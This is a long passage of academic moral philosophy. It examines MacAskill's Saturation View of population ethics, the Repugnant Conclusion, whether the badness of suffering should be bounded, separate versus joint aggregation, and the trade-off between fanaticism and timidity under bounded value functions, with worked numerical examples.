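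MacAskill leaves open whether similarity can be grounded in anything independent, and by default he treats types and distances as mathematical structures chosen to produce an attractive theory. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that this map of types and distances is fitted to the intuitions of the people who drew it. Chappell had already raised the worry about fitting theories to cases, and thought it legitimate to move back and forth between cases and principles. That is a fair defence of the method, but an optimiser needs a specific map, and small changes in how finely it divides types could change which future is best.

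### Barely good lives

The Saturation View can block the Repugnant Conclusion if barely good experiences can affect only a small part of the map. In the nine-cell model they affect only the centre, so their total value can't exceed 1. Two units of wellbeing in a type at the middle of one side are worth 1.5, which is more than any number of barely good experiences.

The usual argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, starts with a population of excellent lives. First, we make everyone slightly better off and add a vast number of barely good lives, which seems no worse. Second, we make everyone equal while raising the average, which seems better. If the added population is large enough, everyone ends up with a life barely worth living. MacAskill accepts both steps if the types of experience stay fixed. In his model, the first step might add 10¹⁰⁰ barely good experiences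 at the centre to a world with vast numbers of the other eight types. But the second step can't give everyone barely good experiences while keeping those eight types, because they don't come in barely good forms. If it replaces them with the centre type, it destroys variety, so it needn't be an improvement.

The ceiling on φ matters as much as the map. A Forethought reader asked why φ should have a ceiling instead of being logarithmic. A logarithm has no ceiling, so enough barely good experiences in the centre cell could outweigh any finite population of excellent lives, though the number needed would grow exponentially with the value to be matched.

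The argument depends mostly on the assumption that barely good experiences are confined to certain types, so that assumption needs its own support. A LessWrong commenter points out that if every type can occur at low wellbeing, the Repugnant Conclusion returns. In the nine-cell model, enough barely good experiences of all eight outer types could then bring overall value arbitrarily close to 9.

MacAskill offers two defences. The first is that types and distances are meant to describe variety worth having, so if a future of barely good experiences would lack anything truly wonderful, it must lack much of that variety. This is consistent, but it relies on a judgement very close to the one the theory was supposed to explain. The second defence relies on an independent idea of similarity. The range from zero to barely positive is a tiny part of the range of possible wellbeing, so it plausibly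 contains little of the variety. Some types of experience, such as riding a bicycle, can be barely good, but creative insight and appreciation of the sublime can't be.

The argument from range fits awkwardly with his claim that wellbeing is not part of an experience's type, because if that is true, a narrow range of wellbeing could still contain many types. The examples are more persuasive, though a faint or distracted moment of insight seems possible. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum finds it equally plausible that barely good lives come in more varieties than excellent ones, and calls the assumption an ad hoc patch. The evidence for the assumption so far is a few examples of experiences and the appeal of the conclusion.

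The restriction doesn't apply to lives that have great joys and great sufferings and are barely worth living overall. Another comment on MacAskill's forum post argues that such lives could contain endlessly many distinct experiences. The total limit on the map stops their value from growing forever, but their joys could still cover the whole map. MacAskill accepts that if experiences are the units, the theory leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion with lives like these, but he doesn't find this version repugnant. Whether these lives would outrank excellent ones depends on their sufferings. If badness saturates in the same way, sufferings as varied as the joys would nearly cancel them out, while sufferings that are all alike would subtract much less.

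### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

A limit that applies across people violates separability, because people unaffected by a choice can change which option is better. The standard complaint is that someone deciding whether to have a child shouldn't need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, a reply to a different theory of population ethics, treats any view as open to this kind of objection to the extent that it is non-separable. Aliens raise the same problem, and nobody can find out how they live.

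MacAskill replies that anyone who values variety has already given up separability, because an experience is only novel in relation to others. If an exact replica of Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, he thinks that would be a good reason to create something else. He also argues that his theory violates separability less than its rivals do. On the Saturation View, the value of two populations together equals the sum of their separate values whenever they affect no region in common, whereas on Ng's variable-value view it almost never does. In the nine-cell model, any two populations affect a common region, because every type affects the centre. But the full theory would have at least trillions of trillions of regions, and each experience would affect very few of them. Egyptians and aliens would then matter to a decision about creating new experiences only if their own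 experiences were very similar to the new ones.

He also suggests that φ should be nearly straight until there are vast numbers of similar experiences. One way is to make the scale enormous, so that it takes, say, 10³⁶ copies to get halfway to the bound. Another is to choose a function such as

φ(x) = x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10).

At x = 0.5, this is within about one part in 10,000 of x, whereas x/(x + 1) is a third lower than x. In ordinary circumstances the theory would then agree closely with the total principle, as Newton's mechanics does with relativity at low speeds.

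But a function that is nearly straight at ordinary scales gives little protection at those scales. Suppose φ(x) = x/(x + 10³⁶) for each type, where x is the number of copies, and ignore any spread to neighbouring types. An optimiser with enough resources for 10³⁰ lives would use them all on copies of the life that yields the most wellbeing per unit of resources. After 10³⁰ copies, the marginal value of another has fallen by only about two parts in a million, so the optimiser would give no resources to a different life that yields even 0.001 per cent less wellbeing per unit. A more sharply curved φ would produce variety sooner, but the lives of Egyptians and aliens would also matter sooner.

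A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that the violations are limited in ordinary situations, but notes that the Repugnant Conclusion isn't an ordinary situation either. The commenter argues that if cases with enormous populations count against the total principle, they should count against the Saturation View too. The commenter also finds it strange that the value of a deeply happy life could depend on unobservable aliens. MacAskill gives a more speculative reply, which assumes that a sufficiently exact psychological copy of someone would be that same person, even without any causal connection. Distant lives similar enough to reduce the value of a new one might then count, to some degree, as parts of the same life, and far fewer people insist on separability within a life. That would make the dependence less strange, but the aliens would be just as hard to observe.

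### When every region is already full

The dependence on distant lives is most serious if the universe is infinite. *Population ethics in an infinite universe* (*Philosophical Studies*) says that widely accepted cosmological theories imply that the universe is probably infinite, and that if so, its population is probably infinite too. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, also consider it possible that our biosphere is one of infinitely many.

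Infinity is a problem for the total principle as well. If total wellbeing is already infinite, adding or removing a finite amount leaves it unchanged. The Saturation View does better if the infinite population is all alike. In the nine-cell model, infinitely many experiences of one type are worth at most 6, so a finite number of different ones can still raise the total. But if the universe contains infinitely many experiences of every type, every cell is at its limit, overall value is exactly 9, and no good act can raise it. A reader raised this case with MacAskill after his May replies, adding that a separable view at least lets people say that a local change is good, even if it can't rank whole infinite worlds.

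The April draft already concedes that such a world "may well be the world we live in". One response MacAskill considers is to accept that a fully saturated world is perfect and that further good experiences add nothing. The response he leans towards is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, a system that includes infinite numbers and infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than any ordinary fraction. If a region has infinite intensity ω, one more unit raises its value by

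(ω + 1)/(ω + 2) − ω/(ω + 1) = 1/((ω + 1)(ω + 2)),

which is infinitesimal but greater than zero. Adding a good experience is then always an improvement.

Comparing infinite collections in this way can depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice, called an ultrafilter. MacAskill thinks this is a minor drawback, because each world still has an ordinary numerical value and the infinitesimals only break ties. But in a universe where every region is full, all choices between good experiences are ties in ordinary value, so they all depend on the infinitesimals. The infinitesimals also heavily favour rare experiences. By the formula above, if one kind of experience is twice as common across the universe as another, an extra instance of it adds only about a quarter as much value. An optimiser choosing between two good experiences would therefore need to know how often each occurs throughout an infinite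 universe, most of which it could never observe.

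## Should the badness of suffering also have a limit?

A *bad* is something that makes the world worse in itself, such as suffering. The Saturation View scores bad experiences separately from good ones, and MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his theory is the difficulty of handling very bad worlds. Anyone who limits the value of goods has to decide how to count bads. Their badness could grow at a constant rate as bads are added, approach a limit equal in size to the limit on goods, or approach a larger limit.

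Suppose g units of good contribute g/(g + 1), which approaches 1 as g grows. The table shows how much b units of suffering could subtract. The three functions have the same slope at zero, so their values are nearly equal for small amounts.

| Suffering, b | Linear: b | Equal limit: b/(b + 1) | Larger limit: 10b/(b + 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 5.00 |
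| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.90 |

If badness is linear, no amount of good can make up for 1 unit of suffering. With the larger limit, no amount of good can make up for about 1.11 units or more. With the equal limit, good outweighs suffering whenever there are more units of good than of suffering.

### If only goods have a limit

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares two hells in a way that makes it intuitive that the badness of suffering has no limit. In Hell One, ten innocent people each suffer great agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day, so the total suffering is nearly a million times greater. If the badness of suffering has a limit, then beyond some total, another person in agony hardly matters. Parfit found this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion.

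He had been considering a limit on the value of happiness in any one period, which would block the Repugnant Conclusion. But if the badness of suffering has no limit, this view leads to what he called the Ridiculous Conclusion. It implies that ten billion people who live about as well as people do today would be a better outcome than some far larger population in which everyone has a much better life that includes some intense suffering. Once the value of happiness has reached its limit, the happiness in each extra life adds nothing, while the suffering still makes the outcome worse.

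Parfit tried to avoid this by separating two kinds of suffering. Suffering is *compensated* if it occurs in a life worth living, and an extra life of that sort doesn't make the outcome worse. Only *uncompensated* suffering, which occurs in lives not worth living, then adds up without limit as the population grows. But this view still implies the Absurd Conclusion. Suppose one person in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living, while nearly everyone else has an excellent life. The outcome is very good if each group of ten billion lives in a different century, but very bad if all the groups live in the same century, on many planets, even though the lives are the same.

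For example, suppose each group of ten billion contributes 1 unit of good and 0.001 units of bad, and the limit on goods applies within each century. A century with one group is worth 0.5 − 0.001 = 0.499, so 10,000 such centuries are worth 4,990. If all 10,000 groups live in one century, their goods add just under 1 and their bads subtract 10, for a total of about −9.

Applying the limit to all of history would make the timing irrelevant, but both outcomes would then score −9. A long and wonderful history would be worse than an empty one because one person in ten billion was unlucky, which seems no easier to accept.

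Parfit concluded that, since suffering can't have a limit, happiness can't have one either. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) still held that diminishing value can't plausibly apply to bad lives, and that it can't plausibly apply only to good ones. Mulgan (2001), in *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view?*, argues that Parfit's original argument fails, but offers a more general objection that he thinks defeats the limited quantity view.

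Conclusions of this kind can arise even without a limit on the value of happiness. One alternative Parfit considered gives no value to extra lives below a certain level of quality, even if they are worth living. Suppose that one person in ten billion suffers terribly and everyone else lives just below that level. On this view, a large enough population like this would be worse than no people at all.

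MacAskill gives a reversed form of the Repugnant Conclusion. If goods have a limit and bads don't, then for any enormous quantity of suffering, there is a worse outcome that consists of far more blissful lives together with a great many lives that are only just not worth living. This is because the badness of the barely bad lives adds up without limit and eventually outweighs the capped value of the bliss.

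Adding risk makes this more extreme. MacAskill compares a guarantee of a billion galaxies of suffering with a guarantee of a billion billion galaxies of bliss plus a tiny chance of many barely bad lives. He sets the chance at one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in digits. If the certain suffering subtracts S and the chance is p, the certain suffering is better whenever the barely bad lives would subtract more than (S + 1)/p. As in Cowen's version of Pascal's Wager, some finite number of these lives is always enough. If someone limited goods to stop tiny chances from dominating choice, tiny chances of suffering would still dominate it.

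If the badness of suffering has no limit, an optimiser will give up pleasure, autonomy, knowledge and friendship together to prevent enough of it, just as unlimited novelty could outweigh those four limited goods. It may also stop producing more good. Suppose every unit of good unavoidably brings 0.001 units of suffering. The overall value of g units of good is then g/(g + 1) − 0.001g, which is highest at about 31 units and negative above 999. The optimiser would stop at about 31 units, however large its budget. Some people will think that reasonably cautious, but if the world already contained 1,000 units of good and the accompanying suffering, the optimiser would prefer an empty world.

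### If suffering has a limit too

A limit on suffering removes these results but produces a different one. Suppose a world contains 1,000 units of suffering and nothing good. Under the equal limit, another million units of suffering would lower its value by just under 0.001, while a hundredth of a unit of good would raise it by about 0.01. An optimiser would therefore accept the two together, even if the added suffering were a trillion units.

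MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. For any amount of suffering, there is some situation in which adding it along with one barely good life is better than adding nothing. On the Saturation View, added suffering counts for little only where there is already a great deal of very similar suffering. A new kind of torment would still count heavily. This restricts the problem to fewer worlds, but the trillionth victim of a familiar torment still seems to matter as much as the first.

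The larger limit postpones the problem. Under the equal limit, a hundredth of a unit of good justifies any further amount of suffering once the world contains 100 units of suffering. When the limit is ten times as large, this happens at about 10,000 units. MacAskill suggests an astronomical limit, with the same nearly straight curve he proposed for goods, so that the problem arises only in cases where our intuitions may be unreliable.

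Raising the limit on bads makes suffering harder to outweigh, but it also makes unlikely disasters affect the optimiser's choices more. Suppose that a project will lead either to a nearly perfect world or to one that is nearly as bad as possible, and the alternative is an empty world worth zero. Under the equal limit, the project is worthwhile unless the chance of the bad world is above a half. If the limit on bads is 10, a chance of about 9 per cent is enough to rule the project out, and if the limit is a trillion, a chance of about one in a trillion is enough.

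If the limit on bads is larger than the limit on goods, some amounts of suffering are also too great for any amount of good to outweigh. MacAskill isn't sure whether this counts against the view. He thinks it's natural for the worst possible world to be further from zero in value than the best one.

The equal limit has a further fault that supports him on this point. Suppose that a world has 10 units of suffering for every unit of good. With 0.1 units of good and 1 of suffering, it scores −0.41. Make everything in it a thousand times larger, and it scores −0.009, because both sides are now near their limits and almost cancel. Expanding a terrible world has made it much better. Under the larger limit, the same expansion takes the score from −0.82 to −8.91, which is at least in the right direction. (The reversal returns, in a milder form, if there are more than a hundred units of suffering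 for each unit of good.)

Giving bads a smaller limit than goods would be worse still, and Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the idea entirely. Suppose goods contribute 2g/(g + 2), which approaches 2, and bads keep their limit of 1. The expanded world, which contains ten times as much suffering as good, then scores about +0.96 and counts as excellent only because it is large.

MacAskill argues that, for an agent who maximises expected value, any lower limit on the badness of suffering will sometimes make additional suffering count for very little. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or you can choose an act that adds one barely good life if the universe is otherwise empty and a trillion more suffering lives if it is full of suffering.

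The barely good life has some definite value in an empty universe. The trillion suffering lives can lower the value of the other universe only as far as the lower limit. If that universe already contains enough suffering, the remaining drop is smaller than the value of the barely good life, so the act has a higher expected value than doing nothing. The argument requires only a limit that a bad enough universe can approach, whatever the shape of the curve and whether or not goods and bads are scored separately.

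If we set the limit so high that no feasible universe came near it, badness would be almost linear over the range that matters, and small risks of vast suffering would dominate again. MacAskill thinks we have to accept fanaticism, give little weight to extra suffering when there is already a great deal of it, or stop maximising expected value. He defends his own choice only on the grounds that the alternatives seem at least as bad.

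### Limiting before or after subtracting

So far, the limits have applied to goods and bads separately, before subtracting the bads from the goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this *separate aggregation*. Under *joint aggregation*, an agent subtracts all the bads from all the goods and then applies one bounded function to the result.

They illustrate the difference with a choice between two options. The first has 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad, and the second has 5 units of good and no bad. Let φ(x) = x/(x + 1) for positive amounts, and let φ(−x) = −φ(x) so that bads mirror goods.

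| | 10 goods, 1 bad | 5 goods, no bads | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: φ(g) − φ(b) | 0.909 − 0.5 = 0.409 | 0.833 | 5 goods |
| Joint: φ(g − b) | φ(9) = 0.9 | 0.833 | 10 goods, 1 bad |

Under separate aggregation, the extra 5 units of good add only 0.076, because goods are already close to their limit. The single bad is the first of its kind, so it counts at almost full strength and subtracts 0.5. Under joint aggregation, the bad only cancels the tenth unit of good, which added very little value.

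The disagreement depends on how close the goods are to their limit. If φ(x) = x/(x + 100), both methods favour the 10 goods with 1 bad. Separate aggregation gives that option a value of 0.081, compared with 0.048 for the 5 goods alone.

In a huge civilisation, goods are extremely close to their limit, so a tiny proportion of bads can be decisive. In their essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill start with what they call a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live in or near our solar system. Suppose that this is good enough to reach half of the upper limit. Now imagine a civilisation that spans all the stars it could ever reach, about 10²² of them, and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bads instead of goods. That is one star system's worth of bads, enough to reach half of the limit on badness. The whole civilisation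 is then worth slightly less than the utopia around a single star.

The next table gives the scores of several futures under φ(x) = x/(x + 1), where x is the number of star systems.

| Future | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| one star system of goods | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² star systems, one of them bad | just under 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 10²² star systems, a tenth of them bad | almost 0 | almost 1 |
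| a million galaxies of goods and a million of bads | 0 | 0 |
| the same, plus one star system of goods | almost 0 | 0.5 |
| the same, plus one star system of bads | almost 0 | −0.5 |

Under separate aggregation, an optimiser would give up nearly all goods to remove the last bads. Two star systems of goods with no bads score 0.67, so it would abandon all but two of the 10²² star systems to get rid of the single bad one. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe this as an obsessive concern with eliminating bads. If badness has a larger limit or none, an even smaller proportion of bads is enough to prompt such a trade.

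The proportion may make this sound more unreasonable than it is. One star system of bads could mean a hundred billion people in misery, and many readers would give up a lot of additional happiness to prevent that. The more serious problem is that further suffering counts for almost nothing once there is already a lot of it. The first bad star system lowers total value by 0.5, but going from a hundred of them to a trillion lowers it by only about 0.01. It is hard to see why the first should matter so much more than all those later ones.

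When outcomes are certain, joint aggregation avoids both results because every added bad cancels a good, even if it is added along with a barely good life. But it allows what Moorhouse and MacAskill call *scale tipping*, shown in the last three rows of the table. If a million galaxies of goods exactly balance a million galaxies of bads, the future is as bad as extinction. Adding one utopia around one star then makes it halfway to the best possible future, while adding one star system of bads instead makes it halfway to the worst. It seems strange for so small a change to make so much difference in a future that large.

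A defender could answer that if the goods and bads cancel out, the extra utopia should count for as much as it would in an empty universe. This is consistent, but it assumes that happiness elsewhere fully makes up for a million galaxies of suffering, which many people doubt.

Joint aggregation also doesn't solve the problems about risk. Suppose that bads exceed goods by 1,000 units, so that the world scores −0.999. A gamble has an even chance of adding enough good to cancel the excess or adding more suffering. However much suffering it might add, its expected score is about −0.5, so the agent should take it. Removing the lower limit would prevent this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the view may then favour extinction. In one of their examples, the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. Extinction would then be preferable to a gamble with a chance of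 just over one in 10,000 of the worst future and the best future otherwise.

Joint aggregation has another disadvantage for someone who wants to protect separate goods. It applies the curve to the total instead of to each good, so the optimiser would go back to making only the good with the most net value per unit of resources. To keep the goods in balance, joint aggregation would have to subtract each bad from a corresponding good, such as pain from pleasure, before applying that good's limit.

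The size of the limit on pain then needs care. Suppose that each of four goods can contribute at most 1, and that pain can lower the score for pleasure to −1 at worst. If autonomy, knowledge and friendship each contribute 0.9, overall value can't fall below 1.7, however much agony the world contains. An optimiser would rank that world above an empty one. For pain to be able to outweigh the other three goods, its limit has to be at least 3. Giving each bad the same limit as its corresponding good can therefore leave the worst suffering with very little influence on the total.

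### Is varied suffering worse?

The Saturation View limits the value of goods because near-copies of a good experience seem to add less than new kinds. If the same were true of bad experiences, there would be a similar reason to limit their badness. MacAskill tests this with two more hells. In Diverse Hell, Satan creates an enormous number of people and tortures each in a distinctive way, and some suffer slightly more than others. In Uniform Hell, he creates the same number of people, all copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell, so the total suffering is greater.

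MacAskill finds Diverse Hell worse, though he says this intuition is less clear than the one about good lives. He looks for support in traditional pictures of hell, such as Dante's *Inferno* and the Buddhist Naraka, which mostly contain many kinds of torment. But that variety partly reflects the idea that a punishment should fit the sin. And Sisyphus's punishment, pushing a boulder up a hill forever, is terrible partly because it is repetitive.

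The arguments for variety among goods don't carry over well to suffering. A world that lacks some wonderful moment seems to have lost something, but nobody would mourn a form of agony that never occurred. Someone facing a very long period of suffering might prefer the same pain throughout or a change of pain. Either preference would probably depend on dread, boredom or getting used to the pain, all of which affect how much the person suffers. If the amount of suffering already includes those effects, there seems to be little reason to think that variety itself makes things worse.

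The intuition is harder to rely on once the amounts are specified. In the nine-cell model, if badness mirrors goodness, suffering of one kind can never subtract more than 6, but about 20 units spread over eight kinds can. Any amount of uniform torture would therefore be less bad than 20 units of varied torture. A person could think Diverse Hell slightly worse than Uniform Hell and still find this impossible to accept.

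In his replies to readers, MacAskill describes his intuitions as mixed and offers a version of the view with many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience. Diverse Hell would then be no worse than an equal quantity of uniform suffering, which fixes the comparison between the two hells. But if that single type has a limit, the change makes the more serious problem worse, because suffering of every kind counts towards the limit. Once there is enough suffering anywhere, even a torment unlike any before it would add almost no badness, whereas with many types of bad experience, only near-copies of earlier suffering would add so little.

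## What is lost when the stakes are very large?

A limit on the value of goods has drawbacks even in a world without suffering. Suppose that an agent maximises expected value, and that x good civilisations, each confined to one solar system, are worth 1 − e^(−x). One civilisation is then worth 0.63, or 63 per cent of the maximum possible value. The agent can keep it or gamble it for 20 billion civilisations, with nothing left if it loses. That is one civilisation for each galaxy that we could ever affect, on Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure. The prize is worth almost exactly 1, so the agent should gamble only if its chance of winning is above 63 per cent. If value were linear, any chance above one in 20 billion would be enough.

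| Civilisations the agent would stake | Chance it needs of winning 20 billion, if value is 1 − e^(−x) | Chance it needs if value is linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 1 | 63% | 1 in 20 billion |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 in 2 billion |
| 100 | all but about 1 in 10⁴³ | 1 in 200 million |

The bound rules out fanaticism. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed utopia in our solar system with a gamble that offers a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. A linear view strongly favours the gamble, although it almost certainly ends in extinction. Under the bounded function, an agent that already has 63 per cent of the maximum value would not trade it for a 0.001 per cent chance of a prize of any size.

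The last two rows show what is lost. An agent with ten civilisations won't stake them on getting two billion times as many if the risk of losing them is more than about one in 22,000. Even without risk, the agent is nearly indifferent to scale, since going from ten civilisations to 20 billion adds only 0.000045 to total value. If a civilisation contains a hundred billion people, the agent would gain as much by creating 4.5 million people in an empty universe.

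Making the value function level off more slowly reduces these losses, but it also makes the agent accept very unlikely gambles again. With the function 1 − e^(−x/k) and k set at 20 billion, the agent would stake its only civilisation on a chance of about one in 12.6 billion.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

The choice between caution and long shots also arises with other value functions. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the payoff by ten and lower its probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life.

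Each ticket seems better than the one before, but the last seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a *reckless* theory, for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, some finite payoff at that probability is better. This is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a *timid* theory, sometimes no increase in a payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability. On a *non-transitive* theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

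If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always find a payoff large enough to make the next ticket better, and he can continue until the probability is as small as he likes. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

An agent that maximises expected value is timid exactly when its value function is bounded. Suppose that x more years are worth 1 − e^(−x/100). The agent accepts three swaps, which take it to 1,000 years with a probability of 0.997, but refuses a fourth, which would take it to 10,000 years with a probability of 0.996. Replacing the 100 with a billion makes the agent stop at ten billion years instead.

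Diminishing returns without a bound are not enough to avoid recklessness. An agent that values x years at ln x stops after about a thousand swaps, when its chance of getting anything is 37 per cent. But if the devil raised the payoff fast enough, instead of multiplying it by ten each time, the agent would keep swapping.

Rejecting transitivity lets us keep all the judgements that make the story puzzling. It was also a way to resolve Temkin's sequence of illnesses, which ran from a fatal disease to headaches. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to reject transitivity, but they think it reasonable for readers to become more confident in doing so, since their arguments raise new problems only for the other two positions. An optimiser that ranks options by their scores can't have non-transitive preferences. An agent that does have them might also pay the devil to exchange the last ticket for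 the first, and then start trading again.

### What timidity costs

A defender of bounds might say that 10,000 years isn't much better than 1,000, so the agent is right to stop. Beckstead and Thomas offer cases where this reply is harder to accept.

Suppose a lottery has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid agent might refuse to exchange it for a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number. Now suppose the original lottery is changed in steps. Each step multiplies the number of people saved by ten in 99 per cent of the winning cases and reduces it by one in the other 1 per cent. Each step seems clearly worthwhile. After 1,000 steps, the lottery has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody, which is the kind of lottery the agent refused. To justify the refusal, the agent must hold that at some step, the loss of one life outweighs a tenfold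 increase that is 99 times more likely.

In another case, an agent chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If the value of ten billion happy years is close enough to the upper bound, the agent chooses the first gamble to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery. Neither gamble involves tiny probabilities, so doubts about our grasp of long odds don't explain this case away.

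Some writers keep value unbounded and ignore outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the possible outcomes can be divided so finely that every one of them falls below it. They repair the rule by discounting only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but it still has odd results. With a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize can still justify giving up any sure payoff, but if that chance drops slightly, to just below the threshold, no increase in the prize can make up for the drop.

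### A defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts the reckless position. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly save one life or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might become common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist. Expected value theory favours the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

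Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong but gives it little weight, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

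He also argues that multiplying every amount by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. The bounded function at the start of this section breaks that rule. One civilisation for certain is worth 0.63 and a 90 per cent chance of two is worth 0.78, so the agent gambles. When both amounts are multiplied by ten, the certain option is worth 0.99995 and the gamble is worth 0.90, so the agent takes the certain option. Wilkinson grants that a hundredth apple may be worth less than the first, but holds that moral value can't diminish this way, since another unit of value is by definition worth one unit.

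That argument works against someone who thinks every life adds the same value but is risk-averse about the total. It has less force against someone who thinks value itself is bounded, because Wilkinson assumes totalism, on which identical lives always add equal value. If one civilisation has 63 per cent of the greatest possible value, then no outcome is ten times as valuable, not even ten such civilisations. The defender of a bound still has to explain why a life adds less value when there are many others, but doesn't have to accept Wilkinson's rule about scale.

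Beckstead and Thomas also describe problems with fanaticism that arise without assuming expected value theory. The St Petersburg gamble offers a half chance of 2 units, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on forever. If value is linear, the gamble has infinite expected value, so it is better than any amount it could yield. Someone who played it and won a trillion units should therefore be willing to give them up to play again. A reckless agent with a different theory can face the same problem, because someone can build a similar gamble from whatever prizes the agent would accept at each probability. By contrast, an agent that values x units at 1 − e^(−x) gives the original gamble an expected value of 0.93, the same as about 2.6 units for certain.

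A reckless agent is also likely to be obsessed with infinite payoffs. If it would give up any sure payoff for a tiny chance of some finite one, it should do so for the same chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that is correctly almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It can build a utopia or do research into infinite value. If its members are obsessed with infinity, they will probably devote nearly all their resources to the research, even as each failure makes them more certain that it can't succeed.

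These cases are the best defence of bounded value, because a bounded agent that maximises expected value avoids both problems. They don't make that agent's choices in the lottery and the coin toss any more attractive. But recklessness seems the worse fault in a powerful optimiser, because a reckless one may give up a good world for a long shot at any time, while a bounded one becomes most unreasonable about risk after it has secured a great deal.

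### A limit on the value of the whole universe

So far, the agent has counted only its own civilisations. If the bound applies to the value of the whole universe, the agent must also count whatever exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the protection disappears in this case. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe and may contain a vast number of alien civilisations. The agent's choices can change its total value only slightly, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. In practice, the agent would treat value as linear, and small chances of vast prizes would dominate its decisions again.

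Suppose there are Z civilisations elsewhere and the value function is f(x) = x/(1 + x). Adding x more civilisations raises total value by

f(Z + x) − f(Z) = x / ((1 + Z)(1 + Z + x)).

If Z is much larger than x, the denominator hardly changes as x grows, so the gain is almost proportional to x.

This doesn't hold for every bounded function at a fixed scale. For 1 − e^(−x), the gain is e^(−Z)(1 − e^(−x)), so the rest of the universe multiplies every possible gain by the same tiny number, e^(−Z), and leaves the shape of the curve unchanged. The table gives the minimum chance of success at which an agent will risk one civilisation to gain 20 billion. The last row assumes that the rest of the universe has one civilisation per galaxy. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate that the universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could reach, which implies about 3 trillion galaxies beyond our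 reach.

| Civilisations elsewhere | Chance needed under 1 − e^(−x) | Chance needed under x/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in a million |
| 3 trillion | 63% | 1 in 19.9 billion |

A stretch of the curve counts as short only if the curve bends little over it. The slope of 1 − e^(−x) falls by 63 per cent with each extra civilisation, however many there are already, so 20 billion more is never a small change. The other function bends more and more gently as Z grows. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion therefore holds for some curves, and for any smooth curve whose scale is large enough compared with what we can affect.

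The table also assumes that the agent knows how many civilisations there are elsewhere. Suppose it is almost sure that there are 3 trillion but thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that there are none. Under x/(1 + x), one more civilisation adds 0.5 in the empty universe and only about 10⁻²⁵ in the full one. Even after multiplying the 0.5 by one in a billion, the agent gives nearly all the weight to the empty universe, and the chance it needs rises from one in 19.9 billion to about 50 per cent.

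An agent with a bounded value function refuses long shots at vast prizes, but it may still bet on unlikely accounts of history. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians believe that the past was wonderful but can't quite rule out conspiracy theories on which it was terrible. The agent can either help everyone alive if the historians are right or help only a few people if the conspiracy theories are true. It may choose the second, because if the historians are right, the world is already close to the bound and there is little value left to add.

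### Theories that limit the value of population

Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result about theories on which the value of a world isn't a sum of the separate values of its lives. One is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average wellbeing. Suppose that Z people whom we can't affect have an average wellbeing of c, and we add n people who each have a wellbeing of w. The average rises by

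n(w − c) / (Z + n).

If Z is much larger than n, this is almost proportional to n. Average utilitarianism then behaves like a critical-level theory, which adds up how far each person's wellbeing is above or below a fixed level c. Hurka's variable-value views do the same, because when Z is large enough, the value of the number of people is already near its ceiling and only changes in the average still make much difference.

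For example, suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, average utilitarianism implies that it is better to help the existing people, however many new ones we could create. If there are also 10¹⁷ others whose average wellbeing is zero, it implies that creating new people is better if we can create more than about 6.7 billion.

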